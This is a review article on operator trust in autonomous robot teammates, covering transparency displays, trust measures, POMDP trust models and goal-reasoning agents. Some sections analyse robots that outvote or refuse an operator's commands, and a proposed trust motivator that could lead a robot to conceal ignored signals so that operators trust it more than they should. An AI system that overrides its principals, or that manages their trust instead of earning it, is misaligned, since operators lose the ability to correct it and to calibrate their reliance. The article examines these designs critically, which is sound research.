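# Operator trust in autonomous robot teammates: the effects of transparency and of the robot's choice of goals

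## What trust in a robot teammate means and how it is measured

In robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), research on operator trust concerns how a person who supervises, directs or works beside a robot decides whether to let it act or to step in. Armies, rescue teams and space agencies all face this question because they use robots that make some decisions themselves. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot arm cleared a table together. The arm could handle every object on the table, including a wine glass, but people new to the robot did not trust it with the glass and stopped it when it reached for it, afraid the glass would fall and break.

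### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the operator's attitude that a machine will help with the operator's goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the operator vulnerable. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about trust between people at work, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Trust matters little when the operator has nothing to lose, so a task with a wine glass, which could break, tests trust differently from one with a plastic bottle.

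The two definitions disagree about whether trust is an intention. A willingness to take a risk is already an intention to act, but Lee and See place trust one step earlier. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this chain, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act or following its advice. Operators' reliance often doesn't match their trust. An operator can trust a machine fully but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine.

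Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the robot can in fact do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. The matching words for behaviour, which Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley, are misuse (relying on a fallible machine too much) and disuse (relying on a capable one too little). Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, set out the combinations, which in simplified form make a two-by-two table:

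| | Operator relies on the robot | Operator overrides or ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is capable of the task** | Proper use | Disuse (the wine glass) |
| **Robot is not capable of the task** | Misuse | Correct refusal |

More trust moves operators from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, which helps the team in the top row and hurts it in the bottom row. Lee and See give real cases of both errors. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The Army report also lists a case outside the four cells, in which the operator rightly overrides the machine but then makes a wrong correction.

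In the table-clearing task, the team earned 3 points if the robot cleared the glass, lost 9 if the robot dropped it, and got nothing if the person took over. Letting the robot go ahead therefore gains points on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. An operator could have equal trust in a robot that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, but stepping in would give up an expected 2.4 points with the first, and not stepping in would lose an expected 1.8 with the second.

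Trust that is accurate on average can also be wrong in particular cases. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to particular functions. An operator who trusts a robot arm with bottles but not with glasses has specific trust, and its accuracy depends on how well the arm handles each.

### Transparency and the SAT model

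One way to improve calibration is to show the operator more of what the robot is doing. Jessie Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts that information into three levels. They adapted it in part from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands them together, and projects what will happen next.

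The Autonomous Squad Member is a useful illustration. It is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad towards a rally point, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes its display. The real display relies largely on icons. In words, invented here for illustration, it might read like this:

- Level 1 covers the robot's current state, goals and planned actions: "Heading for the rally point. Going round an obstacle."
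- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account: "Took the longer route because saving fuel currently outranks saving time."
- Level 3 covers its predictions, including the chance of success and any uncertainty: "Arrival in 14 minutes with 40% of fuel left. Terrain ahead uncertain."

The SAT levels need not build on one another as the stages in Endsley's theory do, so a display can leave one out. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. A fuller display also gives the operator more to read, which can add to their workload.

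The Army report states explicitly that trust need not rise with transparency. If a display reveals that the robot is unreliable, a sensible operator will trust the robot less, and the display has worked as intended. If an experiment reports only whether trust rose, readers cannot tell whether the display succeeded or failed.

### Goals, weights and the order of actions

Hussein Abbass and colleagues define trusted autonomy as the ability to form teams of people, machines or both, whose members make informed and deliberate decisions to delegate risky tasks to one another. A machine can therefore delegate to a person, as well as a person to a machine. The definition does not specify how much the operator delegates, which depends on what the robot is free to choose.

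Goal reasoning is a robot's ability to create, select, change and drop its goals, as well as its plans for reaching them. For example, a robot on patrol with a squad might see the soldiers falling back, infer a threat it cannot see, and drop the patrol to retreat with them.

A robot may also keep the goal it was given and choose the weights, meaning how much it lets one aim count against another. The supply-carrying mule has to reach the rally point in any case, but it can favour speed or favour its reserves. Designers often express such general drives as numbers and call them motivators. (Motivators can feed into the choice of goals too, so a study has to make clear which use it is testing.)

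The goal and the weights can also stay fixed while the robot chooses only the order of its actions, as when the table-clearing robot removes the plastic bottles first and the wine glass later.

These freedoms carry very different risks for the operator. If the robot changes the order, the table still ends up clear. If it changes the weights, the supplies still arrive, perhaps later than the operator wanted. If it changes the goal, the job the operator asked for may not get done. Studies often test the robot's choice of weights or order but make claims about its choice of goals, and those claims need separate evidence. People who come to trust an arm because it started with the bottles have learned that it can lift things, but not whether it would pick a sensible new job.

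### Questionnaires and behaviour

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Min Chen and colleagues used four questions from Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, with answers on a scale of 1 to 7. People rated how well they could predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how much they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score and repeated the questions after every object.

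Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not the same as trust, which makes the question about prediction a doubtful measure of trust. In their example, everyone can predict that a boss will punish the bearer of bad news, so nobody risks telling him anything. This objection matters little for a simple robot arm, but it matters more for a robot that picks its own goals. Such a robot is useful precisely when it departs from the plan, and a momentary surprise can lower its score even if the departure was right.

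On Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, published in 2016, people state what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, act consistently, follow directions and so on. The full version has 40 items and the short one 14. Researchers use the scale widely, and *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) calls the short form a standard method. But the HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) gives Schaefer's paper only 4 checks out of 13 (31%) against guidelines for building questionnaires. The paper doesn't define trust, report a reliability figure or include a factor analysis (a statistical test of which items belong together), and it identifies only 11 of the 14 short-form items.

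When a study tests how transparency or the robot's choice of goals affects trust, the content of those 11 items partly determines the result. Three items cover communication (giving feedback, providing appropriate information and communicating with people). A robot with a new explanatory display can score higher on all three even if the operator is no more willing to let it act. Two other items cover obedience (following directions and performing exactly as instructed), so a robot that rightly replaces its operator's goal will tend to lose points on them.

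The length of a questionnaire is another trade-off. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared two validated questionnaires with a single question about trust in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found the single question about as sensitive. That result holds for scenarios with distinct breaks in trust, and gradual changes in trust may be harder to detect. Williams and colleagues warn that frequent or demanding self-reports disrupt the interaction. Such reports may also make people think about trust more than they would at work.

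Researchers can also measure trust without interrupting the operator, by observing behaviour. They count interventions (the operator stops or corrects the robot), compliance (the operator adopts the plan it proposes) and checking (the operator consults other sources, such as intelligence reports, before deciding). Jessie Chen and colleagues point out that compliance and checking can diverge. Some operators consult only the agent but reject its plan, while others check everything and then adopt it, so a study that records only one of these measures can misjudge an operator's trust.

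The larger weakness is that behaviour has many causes. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but cooperates anyway, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. To an outsider, this looks like trust. In Min Chen and colleagues' table task, a dropped bottle carries no penalty for the team, and they expected even people with low trust to let the robot take the bottles. Letting it do so is therefore poor evidence of trust, because distrust shows only when the stakes are high enough.

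Neither kind of measure shows calibration by itself, since calibration compares trust with what the robot can really do. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and recommend measuring whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, not only whether they approve. Experiments therefore need trials where the robot is wrong, because if it always succeeds, every rise in trust will look like an improvement.

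### Trust as a hidden quantity

Some researchers want the robot itself to estimate trust while it works and to plan accordingly. The mathematics behind much of this work is the Markov decision process (MDP), a way of writing down a problem in which one decision follows another. It has four main parts: the possible states of the world (which objects are still on the table), the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward,

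E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A human partner complicates the robot's planning because what people do next can depend on everything they have seen the robot do. A planner that kept the whole history would soon have too much to compute, so Min Chen and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the operator's trust. The robot cannot observe that number, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The robot assigns a probability to each possible level of trust, together called its belief, and updates this belief after each action the person takes.

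A made-up example shows how the robot revises its estimate of trust. Trust is either low or high, and the robot initially gives each a 50% probability. People with low trust stop it from reaching for the wine glass 8 times in 10, and people with high trust do so 2 times in 10. If the robot reaches for the glass and the person does nothing, the probability of high trust rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. If the robot had reached for a bottle instead, the probability would have barely changed, because nearly everyone allows that.

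Trust also changes as the work goes on. In the model, trust after each step is a multiple of the old trust plus a constant, with some random noise, and the researchers fit separate values for robot success, robot failure and human intervention. Williams and colleagues use a different type of equation that also lets trust respond differently to good and bad performance. Each robot action earns points and also reveals or shifts trust, so a planner can work out that the robot should start with the bottles even though the glass is worth more. The reward doesn't include trust, which matters here only because it changes what the person will do.

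The model assumes, as Min Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that the person and robot share one measure of success, so trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems. That is reasonable for clearing a table, but trust can also have other grounds. Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence and integrity, and Lee and See list a machine's performance, process and purpose. An operator may distrust a robot for doing the wrong job, even if it does that job well and has never failed. A model that updates trust only on success, failure and intervention cannot represent this distrust.

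## Design arguments: robots that choose their own goals

Operators who fear that a robot will do the wrong job have more reason to worry when the robot chooses its own goals. Engineers have nonetheless built such robots, mostly in simulation and often for military use, and they argue that operators would trust them if they were designed well. Their tests usually measure goals completed or points won and rarely involve an operator, so the claim that people would trust these robots still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

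### When a robot has to choose for itself

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) gives two conditions under which it is worth letting a robot choose its goals. One is that the robot loses contact with its operator, because an operator who was always available could steer it. The other is that nobody can list the right goal for every situation in advance, because a robot with such a list could look up its goal.

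An underwater vehicle meets both conditions. It has to surface to communicate with its operator, and a mission can keep it out of contact for weeks. Its sonar gives a poor picture of surroundings that may include fishing nets, mines, currents and other vessels. Mistakes can also be expensive. In 2010 the US Navy lost four of these vehicles, worth a million dollars in total, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search.

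When the operator sets the goal, such as surveying a patch of seabed, the robot only has to work out how to do it, and the operator can check the finished map. If the robot may drop the survey for something else, the operator also has to trust its judgement about what is worth doing, which will often rest on readings the operator hasn't seen.

### Goal-Driven Autonomy

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described one of the simpler designs, Goal-Driven Autonomy, in 2010. Their paper, *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). An ordinary planner receives a goal and works out a list of actions. ARTUE's planner also predicts what the robot should observe after each action, and the agent then repeats four steps as it goes along:

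1. Detect any discrepancy between what the robot observes and what the planner predicted.
2. Explain the discrepancy by generating one or more possible causes.
3. Nominate goals that would suit the situation if the explanation is right.
4. Select among the new goals and those still pending, and pass the choice to the planner.

Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory ran this loop on a small underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle had orders to reach a starting point, survey a region and return. A simulated surface vessel crossed the area during the survey mission. The agent detected unexpected engine noise, attributed it to a vessel within range, and continued the survey. If the vessel also sent out sonar pings, the agent concluded that it was hostile and nominated a new, high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. Once the pings stopped, it returned to the survey.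 Aha reports that the agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water, half of which included pings.

The researchers had written the correct response to a ping into the agent's rules. The trials therefore show that the loop runs on a real vehicle's modest computer, but they reveal little about how well the agent would judge a situation nobody had planned for. The sea was also calm, and the sonar signals were simulated. The explanation step looks fragile too. If a harmless research ship sent out similar pings, the same rules would make the vehicle abandon its survey unnecessarily.

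Some planning researchers argue that a robot does not need a separate process for changing its goals, because a planner built for open-ended environments can perform well without one. Even if they are right about performance, a separate process could help operators, because it leaves an explicit record of which goal changed and why that a display can show them.

Air combat beyond visual range, in which opposing aircraft engage from over 100 kilometres apart, was a harder test of the approach. Aha describes the Tactical Battle Manager, an agent that flies simulated drones as wingmen to a human pilot. It changes its goal when the pilot orders it to, when it expects its current plan to fail, or when a better target appears. In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, it won 165 and lost 5 against an agent that former fighter pilots had helped to design. Fighter pilots who led teams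 of one to three of these drones in a simulator reported that the drones reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions, and were generally positive about them as teammates. However, Aha gives no trust scores and no comparison with wingmen that kept a fixed goal, so the pilots may have liked the drones for reasons unrelated to goal choice.

### M-ARTUE and its motivators

ARTUE used hand-written rules to decide which goals to nominate. An operator can predict what such rules will do, but they cover only the situations the designers thought of. In one test of Goal-Driven Autonomy on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software estimated the vehicle's motion incorrectly. The vehicle strayed far from its route, and the software never reported this to the part of the system that managed goals.

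A robot can also learn from people which goals to choose. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a human trainer watches the agent select and rank its goals and can substitute a different one. The agent then updates its rules so that it will make the trainer's choice in similar situations. The tests used a simulator for urban search and rescue. This method keeps human judgement involved in choosing goals, but it needs a trainer who has time to watch, and the agent may still choose badly in a situation unlike any in its training.

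Wilson, Molineaux and Aha tried a more general approach in 2013 with M-ARTUE, or Motivated ARTUE. It ranks goals using three motivators:

- The social motivator favours goals that come from the operator or teammates.
- The opportunity motivator favours gathering and saving resources and keeping future actions open.
- The exploration motivator favours situations the robot hasn't been in before.

Each motivator m has an urgency, uₘ(s), which measures how pressing it is in the current situation s. Social urgency grows the longer the robot goes without achieving any of the operator's goals. Opportunity urgency grows as the robot uses up resources and has fewer actions available. Exploration urgency starts high and falls, so that the robot explores early and does other things later.

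The other quantity is fitness, fₘ(X), which measures how well a plan would satisfy the motivator. Here X is the sequence of states that the robot expects to pass through while carrying out the plan for goal g. A plan that achieves an operator's goal has high social fitness, for example, and a plan that saves fuel has high opportunity fitness. The robot multiplies urgency by fitness for each motivator, adds up the results, and chooses the goal with the highest total:

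score(g) = Σₘ uₘ(s) × fₘ(X)

The operator's wishes therefore enter the sum as one consideration among several, and the robot can outvote them.

The designers tested M-ARTUE on a simulated Mars mission in which it had to guide up to three rovers past hazards to their destinations within a fixed number of actions. At three levels of difficulty, it performed about as well as ARTUE, which relied on rules that engineers had written for the task. This is a useful engineering result because engineers don't have to write such rules for each new task. But no operators took part, so the test can't show whether people would trust a robot that weighs their orders against its other drives.

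### The proposal to add a trust motivator

In 2018, two of M-ARTUE's designers and their colleagues proposed adding another motivator, a drive to build trust with the operator. It could use inverse trust, the robot's estimate of how much its operator trusts it, to steer the robot towards goals that would raise that estimate. They left this as future work, and no later test of M-ARTUE with a trust motivator appears to have been published.

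In an invented example, an underwater vehicle picks up an unexpected signal partway through a survey. The motivator could have it finish the survey or make a detour to investigate.

| Motivator | Urgency | Fitness of the survey | Fitness of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Opportunity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Exploration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| *Score without trust* | | *0.44* | *0.50* |
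| Trust | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *Score with trust* | | *0.76* | *0.62* |

Without the trust motivator, the vehicle investigates the signal. Adding the motivator makes it finish the survey instead, because the operator expects a survey and would probably trust the vehicle more for delivering one. Any trust urgency above 0.12 is enough to cause this switch. So is a rise in social urgency from 0.3 to above 0.375, which could happen simply because the survey was taking a long time.

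The reversal can help or hurt the team, depending on the signal. Suppose the survey is worth 10 points on time and 7 points late, and the signal has a one-in-five chance of being a distress beacon worth 30 points. The detour is then worth 7 + 6 = 13 points on average, so the trust motivator loses the team an average of 3 points each time it prevents one. If there is a beacon, the team loses 27 points and someone may die. The operator might never find out, because the vehicle returns with a complete survey and no sign that it ignored anything. The operator's trust would then rise after a bad decision, making it less well calibrated.

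The trust motivator would help in other cases. If the signal was almost certainly nothing, the motivator would save the team a detour. It could also make up for information the robot lacks, since operators often have good reasons for the goals they set. But the proposal is designed to maximise trust, and its formula does not distinguish a goal that deserves the operator's trust from one that merely pleases the operator.

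Fitness for trust would also be harder to calculate than the other kinds. The robot can predict from its plan how much fuel it will use, but trust depends partly on how people interpret what it does. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) gives the example of a robot that takes on a task at the limit of its ability. Teammates may see it as reckless and trust it less if they think its goal is selfish, but they may trust it more if they think it is pursuing a team goal and taking a risk for their sake. The same action could therefore have a fitness of 0.3 with one operator and 0.8 with another.

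### Choosing goals from the operator's preferences

A robot could instead estimate what its operator wants, without considering trust. In *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent*, Floyd, Roberts and Aha designed an agent that does this even when its supervisor has stated only some preferences. Supervisors may be in a hurry, may give vague instructions such as "drive slowly", or may not have thought about an issue before it comes up.

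The agent scores each type of goal as +1, 0 or −1 on four factors: time, its own safety, information and humanitarian help. Disposing of a dangerous device, for example, scores −1 on time, +1 on safety, 0 on information and +1 on humanitarian help. The supervisor gives each factor a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent estimates the value of a goal as

utility = C₁f₁p₁ + C₂f₂p₂ + … + Cₙfₙpₙ,

where f is the goal's score on a factor, p is the weight that the supervisor stated for it, and C is a constant. The agent can ignore a factor with no stated weight or give it a default value.

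Suppose, with invented weights and every C set to 1, that a supervisor gives time a weight of 0.5 and humanitarian help 0.9, and doesn't mention the other factors. If the agent ignores unstated factors, disposing of the device has a utility of −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, so it becomes a candidate. If the supervisor mentioned only time, the utility would be −0.5 and the agent would leave the device where it was. A supervisor who says only "be quick" might not realise that the agent would then ignore every optional goal in the experiment, because they all take time.

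The agent also treats the supervisor's goals as hard, meaning that any valid plan must achieve them, and goals it generates itself as soft. It chooses among the soft goals as it plans, looking for a plan that achieves all the hard goals and any soft goals worth more than the actions they require. In the invented survey example, the vehicle would have to finish the survey and could add the detour if it had enough fuel and the signal seemed worth the trip. M-ARTUE pursues one goal at a time, so it would have to choose between the survey and the detour. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* describes a system that also weighs rewards against costs and controls several vehicles at once.

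Floyd and colleagues tested their agent with a simulated supervisor, whose preferences they generated at random. In each mission the agent learned between none and all four of these preferences, and only as low, medium or high. It then met eight unexpected events, such as a damaged path or a person with useful information. The researchers ran 1,000 missions 25 times and compared four versions of the agent:

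| How the agent treats new goals | Mean score per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|
| Weighs them while planning | 30,693 |
| Accepts only those with a high estimated utility | 4,136 |
| Accepts all of them as hard goals | 2,375 |
| Ignores them and pursues only the initial goal | −3,442 |

The version that weighed goals while planning clearly scored highest, partly because it could pick up a less valuable goal near a valuable one. Its advantage over the obedient version in the last row is less informative. The score gave points only for soft goals and subtracted points for every action, so an agent that did exactly what the supervisor asked could never score above zero. The simulated supervisor also judged missions with the same type of formula that the agent used to predict the supervisor's judgement. A real supervisor might object to a side trip for a reason that none of the four factors covers,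 and might trust the agent less even if the trip earned points.

### Making goal changes visible

Designers can also let the robot choose its own goals and make its changes of goal easier to follow. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes work on the simulated supply robot that accompanies an infantry squad. The robot takes many of its cues from the soldiers. One component classifies what they say, another infers what actions they took to produce the scene the robot observes, and a plan recogniser infers their goal. If that goal seems to have changed, a goal selector can change the robot's goal to match, and a planner works out the robot's actions.

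This makes the robot less likely to surprise the soldiers, because its new goal usually follows from something they did. They can also spot a mistake quickly. If the robot starts to retreat because it has misread a change of position as a withdrawal, everyone in the squad knows that no one is withdrawing. The robot's SAT display also helps by showing its current goal and the reasons for it. Experiments must determine whether such a display improves operators' trust or performance.

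*Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts et al., 2014) introduces the Goal Lifecycle, another way to keep track of a robot's goals. Every goal moves through a fixed series of stages. The robot formulates a goal along with its constraints, selects it, expands it into several possible plans, commits to one plan, dispatches it for execution and monitors progress. If something goes wrong, the robot can continue, repair the plan, make new plans, postpone the goal or drop it. At each stage the system records the goal's constraints, the chosen plan, the expected results and any discrepancy. An operator who wants to know why the robot abandoned a goal can therefore look up the stage at which it did so.

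Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM) reduces much of this record to a single number, the uncertainty left in a search. In a simulated disaster, two vehicles have to search an airport and two office buildings for a local official and then set up communications. GRIM measures the uncertainty in each search as the length of the path the vehicles haven't yet searched, and limits how much may remain as time passes. It then predicts how quickly each plan would reduce the uncertainty, picks a plan, and works out the slowest acceptable progress. If the vehicles progress more slowly than that, GRIM checks whether the search is complete, has failed or needs a new plan.

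An operator could follow all of this on one graph with lines for expected progress, the worst acceptable case and the vehicles' actual progress. Aha argues that clear decision points like these are critical for promoting trust in an agent that can change its goals. His group found that GRIM completed more goals in uncertain conditions when it could revise its plans and goals, but the study compared versions of the software in simulation, so it doesn't test the claim about trust.

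The single number also doesn't show whether a vehicle that has travelled its whole path has missed part of the area, so Aha suggests tracking the ground its sensors have covered. GRIM also chooses where to search first without accounting for how likely the official is to be in each building. An operator who sees the uncertainty fall on schedule might therefore trust the search too much.

### Guarantees about behaviour

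Designers can also limit a robot's actions after it has chosen a goal. GRIM derives from the Situated Decision Process, a system that takes orders from an operator, selects goals for a team of vehicles and sends each vehicle its commands. Each vehicle then follows a finite state automaton, a fixed set of behaviours with rules for switching between them. Software builds the automaton from a specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true.

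The specification has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the vehicle will behave as required". Each half states the initial conditions, what may change from one moment to the next, and which conditions must keep coming true. A designer might require a vehicle to search only inside the assigned region and to return to base whenever its fuel is low. The software builds the automaton with transitions that satisfy these requirements, so no one has to check every possible mission by hand.

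An operator who knows these limits can accept more freedom in the choice of goals, because even a poor choice won't send the vehicle outside its region. But the guarantee covers only how the vehicle carries out a goal, not whether the goal is worth pursuing. It also depends on accurate sensors. The underwater vehicle whose software miscalculated its motion could have left its region while its readings showed it was still inside. The calculations also grow quickly with the number of goals, so GRIM assigns missions to individual vehicles before it builds the automata.

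### Robots that refuse a goal

Most goal reasoning agents follow an operator's command whenever the operator is available. Some researchers want agents that can object to a command or refuse it, which they call rebel agents. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues list several reasons why refusal could help the team. A robot helping someone carry a box through a warehouse might stop because it sees an obstacle behind the person. A robot might also refuse because it lacks the battery power for a task, is busy with another teammate's request, or could arrive on time only by driving dangerously. An order to harm someone would conflict with its ethical rules.

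A refusal can lower trust because an operator may not want to depend on a robot that might say no. Refusals also make the robot less predictable, which can lower trust even when it hasn't refused anything. Dannenhauer and colleagues imagine a delivery drone that turns away from its destination because a fire, which the operator can't see, is blocking the route. An operator who knows that the drone can change its goals might assume it has gone to collect a different package. After enough surprises like this, the operator may label the drone untrustworthy and stop using it, even though it behaved sensibly each time. Doing so is easier than asking the tens or hundreds of questions needed to understand what the drone did.

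One argument is that refusal raises trust by demonstrating expertise. A robot that objects at the right moments shows that it understands the task and has noticed something important, so an operator might give it more freedom afterwards. For example, the person carrying the box can turn round, see the obstacle and conclude that the robot was right to stop. Aha accepts that refusal could raise or lower trust, and neither he nor Dannenhauer and colleagues report an experiment that measures the effect.

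The two arguments are compatible if the effect depends on whether the operator can check the robot's reason. In the warehouse, the operator can check in a second, but an operator told about the fire can't check unless the drone sends a picture. Trust should also depend on the robot's record, so if most of its refusals turn out to be mistaken, the operator is right to trust it less. A trust motivator could give a robot a reason to stay quiet about a real danger if it expected a refusal to annoy its operator.

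Dannenhauer and colleagues want the robot to explain itself at several levels of detail. If the operator asks why it abandoned a goal, it might first answer that it found a problem it couldn't resolve, and then, if asked again, name the action it couldn't perform. It usually can't prove that no acceptable plan exists, because there are too many possible plans to check. The operator can instead suggest alternatives, and the planner can show what is wrong with each. Keeping enough information for these explanations is hard on a long mission, where the robot may have taken thousands of actions and changed its goal several times since it last communicated with anyone.

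In their most dramatic example, the drone comes across a serious car crash, abandons its delivery and airlifts the driver to hospital. They concede that current drones probably couldn't do this. The drone later explains that it is programmed to prevent loss of life, and that carrying the driver used the fuel it needed for the delivery. Most operators would accept that explanation. If the drone had abandoned the delivery to photograph an interesting building, an equally clear explanation would probably, and rightly, lower their trust.

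## Computer simulations of robots that seek trust

The trust motivator appears to be untested, but several researchers have simulated robots that seek trust in simpler ways. These robots keep the operator's goal and change only how they pursue it or what they advise the operator to do. Simulation lets researchers run thousands of missions with operators whose preferences they know exactly. But formulas represent the operators, so the results depend on how the researchers expected people to behave.

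### Estimating trust from interruptions

A robot that tries to raise its operator's trust first needs an estimate of it, and a busy operator may have no time for questions. In 2014, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, proposed counting interruptions instead. Their inverse trust estimate is a weighted sum over the commands the operator has given,

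trust = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x is +1 if the robot completed the command without interruption and −1 if the operator interrupted it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, so an interruption because the robot injured someone can count for more than one because it was slow.

The sum resets to zero whenever the robot changes its behaviour. If the sum reaches +5, the robot classes its current behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it. If it falls to −5, the robot tries a different behaviour. Between these thresholds, the robot continues its current behaviour and keeps counting. Floyd and colleagues adapted the idea from a measure by Kaniarasu and colleagues, which counted the operator's warnings and takeovers and agreed closely with trust surveys. That agreement gives some support to the general approach, but not to this particular formula.

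They tested it on a simulated ground vehicle that had to drive between two points in a town. The vehicle could vary its speed and its padding, meaning the distance it tried to keep from obstacles. With 20 possible values for each, it had 400 settings to choose from. Three simulated operators, with 500 trials each, had different reasons to interrupt it:

| Simulated operator | Chance of interrupting a run over 15 seconds | Chance of interrupting after a collision | Settings the robot settled on |
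|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 95% | 5% | At least 3.5 m/s, almost any padding |
| Safety-focused | 5% | 95% | At least 0.4 m of padding, any speed |
| Balanced | 95% | 95% | At least 3.5 m/s and 0.4 m of padding |

The robot therefore found roughly what each operator wanted. It also ruled out some settings that a designer might have approved. For example, a padding of 0.9 metres took the vehicle through a narrow gap where it had to slow down, and it missed the 15-second limit. At 0.8 metres it had room to drive through easily, and at 1.0 metre it took a longer but easier route.

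The search was very slow when the operator rejected the robot's first setting. The robot began each trial with a random setting, which the speed-focused operator accepted in 64% of trials. It tried 20.3 settings per trial on average, so it must have averaged about 55 in the remaining trials. Rejecting a setting takes at least five interruptions, so the operator would have had to interrupt the robot more than 250 times, on average, in each of those trials. Floyd and colleagues accept that a real operator would be unlikely to keep using such a robot.

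The robot probably had trouble finding an acceptable setting because it looked for new settings close to the one that had lasted longest before rejection. A speed-focused operator interrupts nearly every slow run just after 15 seconds, so all the slow settings last about equally long, which gives the robot little information about where to search next. There are 120 slow settings, and in its worst trial the robot tried 126 settings before it found an acceptable one.

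The thresholds can also lead the robot to keep a poor behaviour. If every command has full weight and the operator interrupts 4 commands in 10 at random, the sum will reach +5 before −5 about 88% of the time, and the robot will keep a behaviour that the operator often objects to. An inattentive operator makes this even more likely, because five completed commands without an interruption are enough.

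Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the operator trusts the robot too little. To detect overtrust, they suggest that the robot could occasionally behave badly on purpose and warn the operator if no interruption follows. This might work in a simulator, but on a real vehicle the test could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The robot also misinterprets interruptions prompted by a change of mission, and may adjust how it drives when it should switch to another task.

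### Learning from earlier operators

A robot can shorten the search by reusing settings that worked before. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2014), the robot stores a case after each search that involved random steps. The case lists the settings that failed, how long each took to fail, and the setting that finally worked. When a new operator rejects a setting, the robot finds the case with the most similar failures and tries the setting that worked in that case.

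| Simulated operator | Mean settings tried, random search | Mean settings tried, with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |

The robot needed only 18 to 33 stored cases to achieve this. However, it met the same three operators hundreds of times, and it collected those cases by searching at random in the first few meetings. It would have to search at random again with a real operator whose preference was unfamiliar. Floyd and colleagues point out that preferences also depend on the job, so someone who usually wants speed will probably want care when the robot is carrying hazardous material.

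The group later added a patrol task in which the robot looked for threats. One simulated operator cared mainly about speed and another about detection, and 25 stored cases covered both. This task makes the difference between trust and performance easier to see, because a robot that adapts to the speed-focused operator could miss threats by driving past them too quickly while its estimate of the operator's trust still went up.

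Floyd and Aha then had the robot explain why it had changed its behaviour. As a hypothetical example, it might say that it had sped up because the operator found it too slow. In the 2017 version of this work, they built the explanations from the stored cases, so the robot needed no extra knowledge. They compared the explanations with the operator's own assessment of the robot's behaviour in simulated scenarios, and the two closely matched.

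A close match between the explanation and the operator's feedback means the robot has correctly identified the complaint. But the operator already knows what the complaint was, so the explanation may be more useful to a colleague who takes over the robot later. A close match doesn't show whether the explanation would make either person's trust more accurate.

### The Beta model of trust

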